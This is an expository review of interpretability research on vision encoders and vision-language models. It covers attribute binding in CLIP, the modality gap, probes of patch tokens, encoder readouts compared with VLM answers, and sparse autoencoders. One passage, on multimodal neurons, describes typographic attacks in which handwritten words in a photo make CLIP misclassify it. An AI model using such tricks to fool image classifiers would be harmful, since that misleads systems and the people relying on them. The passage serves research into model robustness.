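The held-out scenes can't rule this out, because a brown cube in a test scene also appears in training, next to a different object. In 2024, Martha Lewis and colleagues had designed a harder split, in which some color-shape pairings never occur in training. The corrected CLIP scored 1.29% on that split, compared with 94.3% after Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled the scenes so that training included every pairing. Fine-tuning the encoders did not solve the problem either, since Lewis and colleagues' own fine-tuned CLIP had scored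 0.25%. Scores this close to zero suggest that both models systematically chose pairings they had seen before.

### A linear correction to the text vectors

The correction, called LABCLIP, replaces the usual similarity $x\cdot y$ between an image vector and a text vector with $x\cdot Ay$. The matrix $A$ starts as the identity, so the similarity is initially unchanged. Koishigarina and colleagues freeze the encoders and train only $A$, using CLIP's contrastive loss and adding colour-swapped captions to each batch as wrong answers.

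A small example shows how a linear map could be enough. Let $b$ be $+1$ if the picture shows an orange square and a blue triangle and $-1$ if the colours are the other way round, and let $b'$ be the same for the caption. Suppose the image vector is $x=s+b\,e_1$ and the text vector is $y=s+b'e_2$, where $s$ is their shared content, $e_1$ and $e_2$ have length one, and all three are at right angles. Then

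$$x\cdot y=\lVert s\rVert^2$$

whatever the pairings are, so CLIP cannot choose between the captions even though each vector contains the answer. A matrix that turns $e_2$ into $e_1$ and leaves $s$ alone gives

$$x\cdot Ay=\lVert s\rVert^2+b\,b'$$

which is larger when caption and picture agree.

CLIP's real vectors seem to be somewhat like this. The weights of the image and text colour probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 on CLEVR, 0.18 on PUG:SPAR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. After the correction, the similarities rose to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65. CLIP also became much better at finding an image's caption among all the captions in a dataset, and its success rate on PUG:SPARE rose from 6% to 90%.

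The evidence is weaker on photographs. The researchers trained a map on captions from COCO, a large set of photographs of everyday scenes, and tested it on two benchmarks, ARO and SugarCrepe. On ARO's attribute test, which comes closest to testing binding, accuracy rose only from 0.63 to 0.69. It rose from 0.63 to 0.82 for relations between objects and from 0.48 to 0.81 for picking out a COCO caption among shuffled versions. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on rearranged captions, scored 0.71, 0.81 and 0.86 on the same tests.

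Some of these gains may have little to do with the image. Shuffling the nouns and adjectives of a caption often produces nonsense, and a map trained on such examples could learn to give nonsense a low score. When Koishigarina and colleagues left the shuffled captions out of training, the attribute score was 0.64 and the COCO shuffling score fell to 0.32, below that of unmodified CLIP. SugarCrepe is a better test because its wrong captions are fluent and sensible. On its word-swapping part, accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.69 without shuffled training captions and to 0.74 with them. On the synthetic datasets, leaving out the shuffled captions made little difference, probably because their ordinary batches already contain captions that differ in a single pairing.

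The correction lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 0.56 to 0.46 with the COCO map, and to 0.51 with a map trained on three million web captions. Linear probes on the image vectors kept their accuracy of 0.75 because the map doesn't change those vectors. One matrix apparently cannot suit both kinds of caption equally well, at least with this training.

The claim that alignment is at fault therefore holds up well for scenes with two objects in familiar pairings. It is still unclear whether alignment explains most of CLIP's errors on photographs.

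### Scenes with more objects

Koishigarina and colleagues repeated the probing on CLEVR scenes with up to ten objects. Accuracy on image embeddings fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, while accuracy on text embeddings stayed above 0.8. The drop is partly due to stricter scoring. If a scene contains three cubes, the cube probe must predict all their colours correctly, so guessing would rarely succeed.

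Koishigarina and colleagues also used a visual search task, where the image contains many green spheres and red cubes and the task is to detect whether there is also one red sphere. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings were more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while captions and a CLIP with random weights stayed at chance. They take this as further evidence of binding, but an accurate count would also solve the task. The image has as many red objects as cubes unless the red sphere is present, which adds one red object, and a linear classifier could pick up that difference. Counting to within one among 35 objects is hard, so binding may still be the more likely explanation.

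These results seem to conflict with those of Michalkiewicz and colleagues, who found that global embeddings failed almost completely with 10 to 50 distractors. But their target was 14 pixels wide on a 384-pixel canvas, about 0.1% of the picture. The distractors came in many shapes and colours instead of two fixed kinds, and the reader had to be right about both a scene and its edited copy. Both sets of results would follow if a global embedding holds the pairings of a few large objects but becomes harder to read as the scene fills up. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most.

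### The modality gap

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space they supposedly share. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, called this the modality gap. The usual measure is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector:

$$\Delta=\Big\lVert\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_i-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\Big\rVert$$

It is tempting to blame this separation for CLIP's trouble with swapped captions, but a simple offset could not cause it. If the gap were one constant vector $g$ added to every text vector, the comparison between two captions would be

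$$x\cdot(y_1+g)-x\cdot(y_2+g)=x\cdot(y_1-y_2)$$

and $g$ would drop out. (Scaling the vectors to length one makes this only approximately true.) LABCLIP's results fit this reasoning. On CLEVR, the correction slightly widened the gap while greatly improving caption matching, although the gap narrowed on the other datasets tested.

Researchers disagree about why the gap arises. *Mind the Gap* traced it to the start of training, when each encoder has random weights and maps all its inputs into its own narrow cone. The contrastive loss then preserves the separation between the cones. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) found that a gap also develops when training starts without one, so the cones can't be the main cause.

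Schrodi and colleagues instead attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to captions that omit too much of what the images show. The image encoder cannot predict which details a caption will mention, so matching pairs can never align fully. The loss can then fall further only by making mismatched pairs less similar, and since CLIP compares images only with texts, this pushes the image and text embeddings apart. They tested this on images of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. The gap shrank as the captions mentioned more of these attributes, and with complete captions training could close even a large initial gap. Cutting real web captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

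The same uncertainty can explain why CLIP's vectors depend more on objects than on attributes. A caption is likely to name the main object in its picture and much less likely to mention any particular attribute, even though attribute words are more frequent overall than object words in LAION-2B, a large set of web captions. When Schrodi and colleagues trained models on captions that always mentioned one chosen attribute, such as colour, the bias shifted to that attribute. But existing models with a weaker bias toward objects did not tend to recognise attributes better.

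Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, argue that the loss creates the separation, even between inputs of the same kind. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, demonstrate this by training two image encoders with identical starting weights on differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, which CLIP reaches by the end of training (equivalent to the scale $t=100$), the two encoders' average vectors ended 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier always identified which encoder a vector came from. At temperatures above about 0.09, the distance was around 0.07 and the classifier did no better than chance.

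Mager and colleagues argue that a low temperature makes unavoidable mistakes add heavily to the loss. Suppose a wrong caption beats the right one by 0.02 in similarity. With only these two captions, the loss at a temperature of 0.01 is $\log(1+e^{2})\approx 2.13$. Halving all differences in similarity lowers it to $\log(1+e^{1})\approx 1.31$. For an image whose right caption leads by 0.1, the same change raises the loss only from about 0.00005 to 0.007. Training can therefore reduce the loss by bringing all similarities closer together, and they argue that this leaves one encoder's vectors in a tight cluster away from the other's.

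The two accounts can be reconciled. The squeezing helps only if some pairs cannot be matched perfectly, and incomplete captions ensure that such pairs exist. Random crops and noise would have the same effect on the digits.

A smaller gap between image and text embeddings does not reliably improve readout with text. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that larger gaps went with slightly better performance, mainly because larger models and datasets improve performance for other reasons. After controlling for such factors, they found signs that smaller gaps went with better performance. Two coordinates were enough to separate images from texts perfectly, but deleting the coordinates with the largest differences made performance worse. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with a loss that also compares some images with images and texts with texts. Compared with fine-tuning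 on the ordinary loss, this cut the gap from 0.88 to 0.12 and raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 51.9% to 54.0%. Raising the temperature to 0.70 cut the gap to 0.02 but lowered accuracy to 15.5%.

### Do patch tokens show which patches form one object?

Binding also has a more basic meaning in vision, which is to group the parts of an image into objects. A global embedding compared with a caption doesn't directly test this. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patch tokens $x$ and $y$ belong to the same object. Their main probe computes

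$$P(\text{same object})=\sigma(x^\top W y+b)$$

with a learned matrix $W$. On photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with outlined objects, its best accuracy was 90.2% for DINOv2 (Large), 84.2% for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE. Always answering "different" scores 72.6%, and a single threshold on the distance between patch embeddings scores 77.2%. MAE's tokens thus gave the probe no advantage over the threshold, and CLIP's gave it about six points.

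A linear probe did much worse, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the network represents the relation in quadratic form. But this failure is weak evidence about the encoder, because a linear score on two tokens can't express sameness however the tokens are encoded, for the same reason that linear probes fail on XOR.

The layer matters here too. In a test image with two identical red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2 represented the cars as separate objects, while the last layers increasingly represented them as one. A patch's position also became harder to read out late in the network. Since only position distinguishes identical cars, Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses it to separate objects and later discards it.

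They also tested whether the network uses this information. At layer 18, they took the part of each token that the probe reads and shuffled it among the image's patches. With retrained segmentation heads, the average overlap between the predicted and true outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. They did not report shuffling an unrelated part of the tokens for comparison, so some of the harm may come from disturbing the tokens, whichever part is shuffled.

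Accuracy over all pairs also hides a strong effect of distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent researcher, measured how the probe's answers change as two patches of one object get farther apart. For DINOv3 on COCO, the average probability of "same object" fell from 0.69 for close patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The curve is close to

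$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

with $\lambda\approx5.5$ patches and $c\approx0.43$. CLIP showed a similar decline. MAE had almost no signal to measure.

Some decline is expected because neighbouring patches look alike. Singal emphasizes the part that doesn't decline, which seems to follow an object's class. On ADE20K, the probes were 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and the gap was only about half as large with a plain cosine threshold. If a dog in a red collar stands beside a dog in a blue one, these probes will be less reliable at telling which patches belong to which dog than at separating a dog from a car.

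## Language models as readers of visual encoders

A language model that receives an encoder's patch tokens could in principle extract anything from them that a small probe can. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens in practice. Vision-language models often did no better than chance on questions where simple readouts of their own encoders performed well.

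### Six tasks with and without a language model

The main comparison used four VLMs that differ only in their encoder: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. In each, a connecting layer links the encoder to the same language model, Vicuna, which has 7 billion parameters. Training left the encoders' weights unchanged, so the direct readout and the VLM use the same encoder.

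All six tasks are multiple-choice. In depth order, the question is which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. Three matching tasks show a reference point in one image and four lettered points in another. The correct letter marks the same point of the same scene (low-level matching), the same part of a similar object (semantic correspondence) or a part with the same function (object affordance). In art style, the question is which of two paintings matches the style of a third, and in 3D object awareness, it is which of three or four images shows a different object from the rest.

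For the matching tasks, the direct readout picks the lettered point whose patch vector has the highest cosine similarity to the reference point's. For 3D object awareness, it picks the image whose summary token is least similar to the others. For art style, it compares which coordinates of the patch vectors tend to be large together, a rough measure of texture. Only the depth-order task required training a head, similar to those used for depth probing, to predict depth maps on NYUv2. The readout then compares the average predicted depth in the two boxes.

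Fu and colleagues also gave each VLM the questions with a blank image. Each cell below gives the accuracy (%) of the direct readout, the VLM and the VLM with a blank image, in that order.

| Task (chance) | DINOv2 | ImageNet labels | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching (25) | 81.9 / 17.0 / 25.1 | 71.9 / 28.7 / 24.3 | 53.2 / 18.1 / 24.5 | 63.2 / 24.6 / 24.0 |
| Semantic correspondence (25) | 53.6 / 22.5 / 29.8 | 42.8 / 30.4 / 31.6 | 38.4 / 29.7 / 29.8 | 39.1 / 30.4 / 31.5 |
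| Object affordance (25) | 41.1 / 15.5 / 15.4 | 38.0 / 17.8 / 16.8 | 29.5 / 17.1 / 14.9 | 24.8 / 14.7 / 16.0 |
| Depth order (50) | 88.7 / 65.3 / 59.7 | 87.0 / 64.0 / 59.3 | 85.2 / 62.3 / 61.8 | 84.0 / 66.3 / 61.2 |
| Art style (50) | 67.5 / 53.0 / 44.6 | 74.4 / 53.0 / 44.0 | 76.1 / 53.8 / 43.9 | 74.4 / 42.7 / 42.8 |
| 3D object awareness (32.5) | 59.8 / 31.5 / 31.1 | 48.2 / 31.1 / 31.3 | 50.3 / 32.8 / 30.7 | 58.7 / 32.0 / 30.7 |

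With DINOv2, accuracy on low-level matching fell from 81.9% to 17.0%, below the 25.1% that the same VLM scored with a blank image. On depth order, it fell from 88.7% to 65.3%, less than 6 points above the blank-image score. The depth question names the two objects, which may be how a VLM beats chance with a blank image. The VLMs chose letters in similar proportions with and without the image, so the below-chance scores on the matching tasks probably come from a bias toward certain letters.

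Averaged over the encoders, low-level matching lost the most, at 45 points. Fu and colleagues write that depth order lost the least, at 21.7 points, but their table shows a loss of only 15 points for semantic correspondence. The direct readouts also fail in some cases. SigLIP's, for example, is at chance on object affordance.

The ranking of encoders also changes. DINOv2 has the best direct readout on five of the six tasks, but the VLM built on it comes first on none. Fu and colleagues therefore warn against judging encoders by the VLMs built on them, as Cambrian-1 did when it favoured encoders trained with text. The warning seems right, but the VLMs' scores on these tests can't reliably rank the encoders either. Some of the test sets have fewer than 200 questions, so a score near 25% has a standard error of at least 3 points, and most of the VLMs' matching scores are close to what they get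 from a blank image.

### Is the language model the bottleneck?

Three further experiments led Fu and colleagues to blame the language model. In the first, they applied the direct readouts for four of the tasks to the image tokens after the connecting layer and at successive layers of the language model. Accuracy held up through most of the network, so the connecting layer had not destroyed the information. In some cases, accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer.

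They then placed up to ten vectors before the question and trained only those vectors on 1,000 examples of the task. This improved accuracy slightly at best, which suggests that bad wording was not the main problem.

They fine-tuned the encoder, the connecting layer or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting about 16.7 million parameters in each case. Tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. On the matching tasks, its attention to the marked points increased. Its preference for certain letters also weakened. They measured this preference by the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model chose each letter and how often that letter was right. On semantic correspondence, the distance fell from 0.337 to 0.078 when they tuned the language model, but rose to 0.393 when they tuned the encoder.

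The comparison favours the direct readout, so these results support a narrower claim than "the language model is the bottleneck". For matching, the readout is given the positions of all five points and a rule for comparing them, so it only has to do the comparison. The VLM also has to find the red circles, read the letters beside them, work out what the question asks and output a letter, and an error at any step lowers its score.

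Unlike the VLM, the depth readout had been trained for its task. Fu and colleagues report that VLM training adjusted only the connecting layer. If so, Vicuna's own weights had never been trained on images, and its improvement after fine-tuning may indicate that its earlier performance was limited more by a lack of training than by an inability to read the tokens.

The VLMs also received each question's images stitched into a single picture. This probably doesn't fully explain their poor results, because models that accept several images did little better on 3D object awareness. Qwen-VL scored 43.0%, while LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3 stayed close to chance.

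### Image tokens inside the language model

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath et al., 2025) examines the value vectors that attention heads compute from image tokens. In most VLMs, the image comes before the question and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the question cannot affect these vectors. They contain the image information available to later text tokens.

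In LLaVA-OneVision, a VLM built on SigLIP, matching with the best attention head's values was correct for 46.1% of points on SPair-71k, the dataset used in Fu and colleagues' semantic correspondence test. Matching with the vectors entering the language model was correct for 36.9%. The language model's early and middle layers therefore seem to make visual information easier to read out, although Liu and colleagues took the best result from all heads and layers, which somewhat inflates the language model's score. Segmentation accuracy was highest at layers 14 and 15 and fell steeply in later layers.

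LLaVA-OneVision fine-tuned SigLIP along with the rest of the system, which apparently made information in the encoder harder to read out. On all six of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the original SigLIP did better than the fine-tuned encoder with its connecting layer. On three segmentation tasks, it also did better than the best head in the language model.

Liu and colleagues then counted how often the value vectors gave the right answer while the VLM gave a wrong one. This happened on 33.3% of art style questions, but luck accounts for some of that, since two readers guessing independently between two options would do the same on 25%. The difference in overall accuracy is clearer, as it works out at 81% for the value vectors and 54% for the VLM. On semantic correspondence, the same calculation gives 41% and 36%, so the gap depends a good deal on the task.

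Some image tokens can reduce a language model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues found image-token keys that hardly varied from one image to another. When they stopped text tokens from attending to these keys in the last ten layers, the score on POPE, a test for objects that a model wrongly reports seeing, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking the keys in early layers made performance much worse.

An earlier study, *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024), suggests that language models get information from images by two routes. It tested InternVL2, a VLM with 76 billion parameters, by blocking parts of its attention while it described photographs. When the words of the answer could not attend to image tokens, the descriptions still agreed fairly well with the original ones about which objects were present (an F1 score of 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement), because the words of the request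 contained a summary of the image. When that route was blocked instead, the score fell to zero. To describe details of an object, the model attended directly to the image tokens at the object's location. A question about four exact points depends heavily on this second route, which may be why it is harder than describing the scene.

### Do newer models still show the gap?

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) tested six VLMs released in 2025: four sizes of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Zhang generated new questions using photographs from HPatches and SPair-71k, the sources of Fu and colleagues' low-level matching and semantic correspondence tests. Chance accuracy is 25%. The readout percentages below are calculated from differences that Zhang reports. The readouts are given the locations of the marked points and use the image tokens either inside the language model or at the encoder's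 output.

| Model | HPatches: VLM | HPatches: readout | SPair-71k: VLM | SPair-71k: readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.0 | 86.2 | 43.8 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.0 | 78.2 | 40.7 | 49.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54.3 | 91.2 | 35.5 | 56.9 |

These models, at least, therefore no longer perform near chance on low-level matching. The gap remains, ranging from about 9 to 37 points in the table. The tests do not include depth order, and outsiders cannot run the same comparison on closed models because they cannot access the encoders.

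Zhang also trained probes on the vector at the position where the VLM produces its answer, which removes the probes' advantage of knowing where the points are. On photographs, these probes never beat the VLM by more than 2.6 percentage points once Zhang had corrected for the VLM's preference for certain answer letters. The result of the comparison had not reached the answer position in a form that the probe could read. But on pairs of identical drawn squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly and the probe 64%, so the information had reached the answer position but did not determine the VLM's answer.

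Haz Sameen Shahgir and colleagues had argued in 2026 that VLMs are worst at matching things without names. In Zhang's tests, however, the gap in accuracy between the probe and the VLM was nearly the same for familiar outlines as for squiggles. Names made both more accurate.

Zhang's fine-tuning results are better evidence about the encoder. Zhang froze the encoder and adjusted only 32 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, the ones that compare tokens of the second image with those of the first. This changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters. After 2,000 training questions, accuracy on SPair-71k rose from 43.0% to 71.2%, and accuracy on HPatches, which was not used in training, rose from 78.2% to 93.4%.

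The choice of heads mattered less than these gains suggest. Adjusting random heads in the same layers gave 67.7% on SPair-71k, and adjusting a similar number of parameters spread across all layers gave 79.2%. The 79.2% is well above the 59.6% from Zhang's direct readout (on different questions from the same dataset), so the encoder's tokens contained much more usable information about the right match than the readout could extract.

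### How many errors come from unused information?

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often a VLM's image tokens contain the evidence for the right answer when the VLM answers wrongly. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in crowded photographs. Their attribute probe takes the image tokens inside the object's box at every layer of the language model and passes them through the model's output layer, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. A small classifier then takes as input how high the right word ("red") ranks against its alternatives. A separate probe checks that the tokens represent the object.

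Both probes found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the probes, Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object and derived a lower bound on the true share $\mu$ of errors with evidence present:

$$\mu\;\ge\;1-\frac{P(\text{no evidence detected}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{no evidence detected after adding noise}\mid\text{error})}$$

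This gives 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The bound assumes that the probes miss evidence at least as often when it is absent as when noise has weakened it. That assumption could fail if the language model fills in plausible attributes from context. For example, "red" might rank highly for the tokens of a fire engine even if the encoder had lost the engine's colour.

To test this diagnosis, Veikherman and colleagues increased the text's attention to the object's region. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. The difference supports the diagnosis, but most errors in the first group remained. Some of the corrections in the second group may mean the probes had missed evidence. Because the probes read tokens inside the language model, a probe's failure also can't show whether the encoder never had the information or a later layer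 lost it.

### What a language model can compensate for

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Shengbang Tong and colleagues had attributed more of the problem to encoders. They traced VLM errors to pairs of visibly different images that CLIP embeds almost identically, and proposed combining several encoders. Fu and colleagues doubt that combining encoders would fix the underlying problem. Two images can have nearly the same global embedding but different patch tokens, and most VLMs use the patch tokens. These pairs therefore show a weakness in CLIP's global embedding, but they don't establish what a language model could read from the patch tokens.

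Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the patch tokens on purpose. Their task was to identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, in three kinds of VLM that use CLIP. The data covered 2,840 regions in 567 photographs. For each patch in a region, they used the language model's output layer to rank the vocabulary and scored the position of the right word:

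$$r=1-\frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log(\text{vocabulary size})}$$

In a vocabulary of 32,000 words, tenth place scores about 0.78. The score for a region is that of its best patch.

Identifying a small patch of fur as an ear requires context from the rest of the animal. Takishita and colleagues blocked attention between the part and everything else to remove that context. With normal attention, scores averaged 0.8 or more. Blocking attention only in the language model lowered them slightly, so CLIP had already put most of the context into the part's tokens. Blocking it in both CLIP and the language model lowered them sharply. When attention was blocked only in CLIP, scores recovered most of the way to normal because the language model gathered the context from the other tokens.

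The finding is narrower than the title suggests, because the other tokens still contained information about the cat's body, and the language model only had to combine it with the tokens for the ear. If two photographs produced identical patch tokens, no language model could tell them apart. Fu and colleagues' results for InternVL are consistent with this limit, since the full VLM did no better where direct readout of its encoder did poorly.

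### Telling a missing representation from a failed reader

A VLM's wrong answer doesn't show whether the encoder lacks the information or the language model fails to use it. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't read. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 frozen encoders, including ten taken from the VLMs it tested, and compared each result with probes trained on shuffled answers. The probes used averaged features, so the paper treats scores near the shuffled baseline as a limit of those probes, not as proof that the information is absent.

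A probe's failure is more informative when the same probe succeeds on a matched set of images. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) trained linear probes on the encoders of six VLMs to tell altered images from the originals. The probes scored 0.86 to 0.91 on images chosen because a VLM was more sensitive to visual changes in them. It would therefore be hard to explain a low score on the remaining images by the probe's capacity alone.

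The most useful experiment keeps the encoder frozen and trains the language model on the task, as Zhang did. If accuracy rises on new images, stays at chance on blank images and carries over to another dataset, the tokens contained the information and the original language model had failed to use it. If training doesn't help, the next test is to train the same language model in the same way on a different encoder's tokens. If that works, the first encoder's tokens lack the information in any form this kind of language model can learn to use.

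## Neurons, directions and sparse dictionaries as units of representation

A probe tests for a property that someone has already chosen, such as depth or the colour of a collar. Researchers who want an inventory of what an encoder represents, including things nobody thought to test for, have to divide its vectors into parts and examine each one. Early work on CLIP used single neurons as the parts, most current work uses directions in the vector space, and a 2025 proposal uses regions.

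### Single neurons in CLIP

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, or one channel in a convolutional network. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons in a convolutional CLIP model by collecting the images that activated a neuron most and by adjusting the pixels of an artificial image to activate it as strongly as possible. One neuron responded to spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Others responded to emotions, famous people or art styles, and a few seemed to count. OpenAI, whose researchers did the work, reported that most neurons in the model were easy to interpret.

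If a neuron responds both to an object and to writing about it, then writing might lead CLIP to detect an object that isn't there. A "finance" neuron responded to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, and the team got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron. Handwritten words in a photograph often worked too, so these typographic attacks need only pen and paper. The idea for the attacks didn't come from the neurons alone, since Alec Radford proposed them after the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images. An added word also changes many coordinates at once. The attacks therefore show that CLIP's classifications depend on written text, but they are only indirect evidence that the classifications depend on any particular neuron.

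Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Such a neuron can be hard to distinguish from one that reflects a learned association. OpenAI found a neuron in CLIP that responded both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas, and reported it as a harmful bias because photo-tagging systems had made the same error before. CLIP may associate the two throughout its vectors, or the neuron may respond to two separate features that the rest of the vector keeps apart. A system that relies on the neuron would be harmful in either case, but the problem would extend to every classifier built on CLIP's vectors only if the association runs throughout them. We can't tell which case applies from the images that activate the neuron.

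CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but the team found no neuron that responded specifically to the city. The recognition also didn't break down neatly into parts such as "California" and "city". OpenAI guessed that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated shape, and later researchers have debated roughly this question.

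### The linear representation hypothesis

If each feature had its own neuron, an encoder with 768 coordinates could have at most 768 features. The hypothesis that features are directions allows many more. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state it formally. A vector $a$ with $d$ coordinates satisfies the linear representation hypothesis if

$$a=zD=\sum_{i=1}^{c}z_iD_i$$

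under three conditions:

- The dictionary $D$ has many more entries than the space has dimensions, $c\gg d$.
- The entries have length one and are nearly at right angles, so that $|D_i\cdot D_j|\le\varepsilon$ for every pair.
- At most $k$ of the strengths $z_i$ differ from zero, with $k\ll c$.

A sparse dictionary describes an encoder only if the same dictionary works for all of the encoder's vectors. The definition doesn't require the dictionary's directions to be interpretable to people.

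A high-dimensional space can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Fel and colleagues searched numerically for the most spread-out arrangement of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, and found one in which no pair had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.066, which puts every pair within four degrees of a right angle.

Sparsity matters because the small overlaps add up. A reader that measures feature $i$ by the product $a\cdot D_i$ gets

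$$a\cdot D_i=z_i+\sum_{j\ne i}z_j\,(D_j\cdot D_i)$$

With eight features active at strength 1 in that arrangement, the error is at most $7\times0.066\approx0.46$, and usually much smaller because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. With a hundred active features, the error could reach 6.5, far more than the feature's own strength of 1.

### Three features in a plane

The same trade-off appears with three features in two dimensions, 120° apart:

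$$D_1=(1,0),\qquad D_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad D_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Any two have a product of $-\tfrac12$. Let the readout be $\hat z_i=\max(0,\,a\cdot D_i)$, which sets negative values to zero.

| True strengths | Vector $a$ | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | $D_1$ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | $D_1+D_2=-D_3$ | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | $D_1+0.4D_2$ | 0.8, 0, 0 |
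| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout recovers a single feature exactly, because its interference with the other two is negative and the readout sets negative values to zero. When two equal features are active, each comes back at half strength. If one is much weaker than the other, the weaker one disappears from the readout. A readout designed for at most two active features could still recover the true strengths in these cases, because the vector still contains that information. Three equal features cancel, which leaves the same vector as an image with none of them, so no readout can distinguish the two images.

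### Training a sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis holds, finding the features means finding the dictionary, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher first records vectors from one layer of the frozen encoder for many images. The SAE computes a score for every dictionary entry from each vector $v$, sets most of the scores to zero, and rebuilds the vector from the rest:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=zD+b$$

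Training adjusts $W$, $D$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error $\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2$. No labels enter at any point.

SAEs can make $z$ sparse in several ways. The original SAEs penalize the sum of the strengths. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores for each vector. BatchTopK keeps the $n\times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ vectors, so a complicated patch can use more entries than a plain one. Some entries stop being active at all during training. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to add a second loss that trains the most promising of these dead entries to predict whatever the other entries failed to rebuild.

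Researchers also choose the dictionary's size. Ro and colleagues used 32 entries per coordinate, or 24,576 for a Base-size CLIP model. With about 30 entries active per token, the SAE left 10% of the variance in CLIP's patch tokens unexplained. The same settings left 4% unexplained for DINOv2 and 22% for DeiT III at the same model size, so they don't describe all encoders equally well.

Older methods solve the same problem under other constraints. K-means clustering allows one active entry per vector, and principal component analysis requires entries at right angles. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with methods of this family on four vision models and found that SAEs rebuilt the vectors more accurately at the same sparsity but were much less reproducible.

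### Do two training runs find the same features?

To measure stability, Fel and colleagues trained the same SAE several times on the same data with different random seeds. They then paired the entries of two of the resulting dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, that average was only about 0.5. In their example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no good counterpart in another. As a first approximation, they interpreted the 0.5 to mean that half the concepts survived and half were new. However, the average would also be 0.5 if every entry were 60° from its partner, in which case none of the pairs would match closely.

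Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, restricts where dictionary entries can lie. Each must be a weighted average of real activations:

$$D=WC,\qquad W_{ij}\ge0,\qquad \sum_jW_{ij}=1$$

The rows of $C$ are typically cluster centres from k-means. A relaxed version lets each dictionary entry move a short distance $\delta$ away from a weighted average of these rows. The archetypal dictionaries were about as consistent across runs as those from older methods, and the relaxed version rebuilt activations as accurately as ordinary SAEs.

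*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) disputes the explanation. In the standard implementation, every archetypal run starts with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so two runs agree perfectly before training, whereas ordinary SAEs start from different random dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung gave both kinds random starts on Pythia, a small language model, and tracked the average cosine distance from each dictionary entry to its nearest counterpart. After 50 million tokens, this distance had fallen to about 0.17 for the ordinary SAE and 0.35 for the archetypal one. They also point out that cosine similarity overstates agreement when activations share a large average component. The cluster centres for DINOv2 have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another, which drops to zero once that component is subtracted.

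Whatever the exact numbers, I think agreement between two runs is evidence that a feature belongs to the encoder only if the runs could have disagreed.

 The archetypal constraint keeps its other merits, since every entry is still a combination of real activations.

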